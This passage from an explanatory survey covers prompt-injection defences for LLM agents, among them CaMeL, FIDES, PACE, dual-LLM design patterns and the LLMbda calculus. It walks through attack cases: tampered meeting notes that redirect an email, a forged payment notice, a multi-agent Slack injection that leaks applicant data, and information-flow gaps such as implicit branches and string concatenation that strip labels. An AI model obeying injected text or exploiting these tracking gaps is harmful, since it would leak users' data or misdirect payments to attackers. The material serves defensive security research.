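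Fei and colleagues propose letting the agent still read the summary but giving the policy writer only the user's messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the program adds when the message arrives. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows no actions. In 40 attacked sessions, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without this protection and none with it, while completed tasks rose from 9 to 13.

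In a simpler change, OpenAI has had the Codex component that reviews risky actions attribute summaries to the assistant instead of the user since 15 October 2026. When the researchers rewrote a saved summary to include a request the user never made, the older version approved 5 of 33 malicious calls and the newer one approved none. But in the researchers' own version of such a filter, an agent that could write to its saved session files could still pass off an old record as a new message from the user.

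Neither fix helps if the user never states the account number and simply asks the agent to pay whatever the notice specifies. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges such a notice by its text alone:

chance of allowing a genuine notice − chance of allowing a forged one ≤ D

D measures how different genuine and forged notices are as text, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If the attacker copies the landlord's format exactly, D is 0, and the system will allow the forgery as often as the real notice. To tell them apart, it needs evidence of where the notice came from, such as the landlord's digital signature.

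## Separating untrusted data from decisions: CaMeL

Information-flow control lets an agent track where a notice came from. The program around the model labels every piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and enforces rules on where that data may go.

Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s for ordinary programs, which handle each value separately. In an agent, as in taint analysis, everything the model writes after reading an untrusted email has to count as untrusted, so strict rules would let the agent do very little. One way to avoid this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

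### Two models with different jobs

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes work between them and stores text in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

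1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`.

The privileged model receives only the variable names. If the email contains an instruction to forward password resets, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may return a choice from a fixed list of categories, as long as the controller checks that the answer is on the list.

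The pattern protects the choice of tools but not the values the tools receive. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then sends the document there. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* with pointing out this flaw, which the paper introduced CaMeL to address.

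### Sending Bob the document

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified plan might be:

```python
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
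document = find_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL runs this code in its own interpreter, which tracks how each value depends on earlier ones. The address came from the notes, for example, so it inherits their label. When two values combine, anyone who influenced either one has influenced the result, but only people who may read both may read it:

influences(x with y) = influences(x) ∪ influences(y)

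readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the user, Bob and an outside contractor can all read and edit the notes. The document is a budget that the user wrote and that only the user and Bob can read.

| Value | Who may have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| File name and questions in the plan | User | Anyone |
| `notes` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob, contractor |
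| `address` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob, contractor |
| `title` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob, contractor |
| `document` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob |

The contractor didn't write the budget but may have influenced which document the program fetched.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. One possible policy for `send_email` is that the recipient must have permission to read the attachment. If the notes are genuine, the budget goes to Bob. If the contractor has replaced Bob's address with an outsider's, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user. It does the same if the contractor has changed the title to that of a salary file Bob isn't allowed to read. But if the new title belongs to another document Bob is allowed to read, the call goes through and Bob gets the wrong document.

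A policy that checked only the source of the address would be stricter, but it would flag Bob's real address too, since that comes from the notes. The policy therefore determines how often the assistant interrupts the user.

The design also improves privacy, as Willison notes. The company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could handle it.

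### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data may determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add a branch. The second part is that the system enforces its policy on every tool call.

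As with Progent's check, neither part requires a model to recognise an attack. The guarantee holds only if the user's request contains no hostile text, the labels are correct, the policies forbid the right things, and the interpreter tracks every flow of data.

The plan also has to be narrow. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. Two attacks succeeded this way. Every call was in the plan, so control-flow integrity held but didn't stop them.

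### Results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Garby and colleagues report that two injections were counted as successful, but that neither broke the guarantee. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, a case CaMeL's designers consider outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

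The reruns suggest that the average hides large differences between settings. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on reduced this to 37.5% with either model, though CaMeL then blocked every attack in the runs that finished. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points. Banking is also an unusually hard setting for this defence, because many of its tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents.

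Garby and colleagues also counted how many attacks the plan can stop by itself. Of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, 97 require a tool call or file read that the user's task would never involve. Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything stops nearly all of these without labels. The other 47 need the labels and policies.

### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also builds on the dual-LLM pattern but plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns something untrusted, FIDES puts that part in a variable and shows the model the rest. The model can read the variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential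 action the model chooses afterwards.

This lets the planner handle some tasks that depend on the content of untrusted data. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and show the planner that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker can change the answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a list of eight possible tasks would give an attacker three bits.

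Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column below is the average of their results for the four settings without attacks. The injection counts leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

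The researchers emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies, but it completes 34 points fewer than an agent with no defence, which is the comparison most users would notice. A better planner narrows the gap. With no policy checks, FIDES was 6.3% behind the ordinary agent when using OpenAI's o1, compared with about 24% when using GPT-4o.

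The security result also relied on unusually good labels. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but nobody can do this for attacks that haven't happened yet. They also left the yes-or-no restriction out of the tests, so the results don't show how well that restriction works.

### PACE: checking the finished call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's model read everything and checks each tool call just before it runs. One check traces where the call's arguments came from and proposes blocking the call if untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect. The other compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, much as Progent does.

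PACE reduces task completion in ordinary use much less, by at most three percentage points. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But its proof does not cover the version tested in the experiments. The proof requires the final action to preserve the separation that the tracing check calculated, while the tested version can restore a blocked call if the permissions check approves it. Most of the measured security came from the permissions check. The tracing check recognises a secret in several encodings but can miss one that the model has paraphrased or translated. Adaptive attacks reached none of 30 forbidden targets, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to nearly 10%.

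### Patterns for narrower agents

Many applications don't need a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that such agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six ways to build more limited ones. All six follow the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

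| Pattern | How the agent works | What an injection can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Using what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a call, such as an email's text | Changing the plan midway |
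| Map-reduce | Has a separate model process each document and return a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified | Free comparison between documents |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another | Supply a false value for an argument | A planner that can see the data |
| Code, then execute | Writes the plan as a program, as CaMeL does | Supply a false value that the policy allows | Actions the program didn't provide for |
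| Context minimisation | Removes the user's prompt before writing the answer | Influence the search but not the wording of the answer | Details of the original request |

The last pattern is for hostile users, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The other patterns mainly deal with outside text. For instance, to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, a map-reduce agent would have an isolated model examine each file and return only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file included, but could do the same by uploading a fake invoice.

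### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter tracking labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found three ways for data to lose its label there. In the simplest, ordinary Python code inserts an untrusted value into a longer string, and the interpreter treats the result as trusted. A privileged model could easily write such code by accident. If it built the recipient field this way from the address in the meeting notes, a policy that checks the address's source could accept an attacker's address.

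Another gap involves code that doesn't run. In this version of a textbook example, the bank balance is secret:

```python
flag = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: flag = False
if flag:            rich = False
if rich:            send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the balance is high, `flag` becomes false and the interpreter marks it as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` keeps its public label and the policy allows the email. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends nothing. The outsider learns whether the balance is high or low by seeing if an email arrives.

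The third gap is in the loop that retries failed plans, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. An attacker could recover the whole secret by repeating the process.

The last two gaps are probably hard to exploit, because the privileged model writes the plan without reading the attacker's text. They still matter, because the main reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks is its guarantee, and nobody has proved that its interpreter provides it.

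Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a program passes the labels on. They proved that secret data can't affect public results, except by influencing whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

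Their agent, Randori, first practises its plan in a simulated world, so that errors caused by real data can't influence the next attempt. When the task requires it, the plan may also "endorse" an untrusted value, meaning relabel it as trusted. Using GPT-5.2 with its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. That is twice CaMeL's rate with policies, though Randori enforces only some of those policies.

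FIDES deliberately excludes flows like the one in the bank example from its guarantee. The guarantee covers secrets that the agent copies into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from which tools run or how long they take. If an assistant emails a supplier only when a quote is below a secret budget, the email reveals that the budget is above the quote. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking all such flows would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly contact anyone after reading private data.

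### Labels that are wrong at the source

Even perfect tracking can't correct a label that was wrong from the start. All these systems trust the user's messages, but Willison warned in 2023 that a user might paste text from an attacker. Missing labels cause a similar problem. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so an attacker could exploit a source that a developer forgot to label.

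Labels can also disappear when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept this text in variables, so it didn't change their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as the user's words and added an email to the attacker. The researchers had switched policies off, but a policy based on sources might not have helped, because the attacker's address now appeared to come from the user. Compaction causes the same mistake when it turns a summary into a user message.

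The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two results is too small to indicate much about how common such attacks would be, but the Slack example shows that they are possible. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

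### False content in a permitted action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Under a fixed plan, a hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient or another email, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that it can change the text the manager receives. Similarly, an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A policy that required trusted content would prevent both, but the assistant could no longer summarise a stranger's email for anyone.

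Two of the 1,296 attacks against Randori succeeded, and both exploited this limit. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can identify who could have edited the file, but not whether the bill is real. Randori had permission to endorse the file, so it paid. Without that permission, it would have blocked the attack but could not have done the legitimate task.

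Like Progent, FIDES normally checks only tool calls, so it would not stop a leak through an image in an answer, as in EchoLeak. But its design also allows a policy check before the application displays an answer.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. Li and colleagues found that its performance dropped severely on AgentDyn, where every task requires replanning. They counted only six such tasks in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues also included any task where the planner must see data to choose its calls or its answer. Their percentages correspond to about 20 of the 97 tasks, mostly in the banking and Slack settings. By either count, the 77% on AgentDojo comes mostly from tasks that suit CaMeL.

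*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes letting outside data influence the plan, but allowing the agent to take an action only if everyone who influenced that action has permission to take it. If Ava asks the agent to update a customer record using Ben's report, both Ava and Ben must have permission to update it. This would work for colleagues, but a supplier normally has no permissions inside the company, so an email assistant could do little after reading a supplier's message. The guarantee also requires a complete record of who influenced the model. The only AgentDojo runs so far were read-only.

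The usual fallback is to ask the user for approval. Willison expected in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain policies and may tire of approving actions. Labels can at least make these requests easier to judge. In Bob's case, the assistant could explain that the address came from notes the contractor can edit, instead of only asking whether to send the email.

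### Testing and adoption by late 2026

CaMeL is hard to add to an existing product because developers have to rewrite the agent around its interpreter. FIDES requires a new planner, while Progent can be placed in front of an existing agent without changing it. The same difficulty affects research. *Evolution Under Fire* (November 2026), a study of agent defences, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because the test setup could not represent its interpreter and policies without replacing the core of the defence.

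Narisetty and colleagues also point out that most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed attacks. Because the privileged model doesn't read injected text, an adaptive attacker would have more reason to look for a missing label, a loose policy or a false value that the policy accepts than for wording that fools that model. A standard set of injected instructions hardly tests for these weaknesses.

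Products can adopt part of CaMeL's design without a full interpreter. Chrome does this by keeping web content away from the component that chooses which origins an agent can access.
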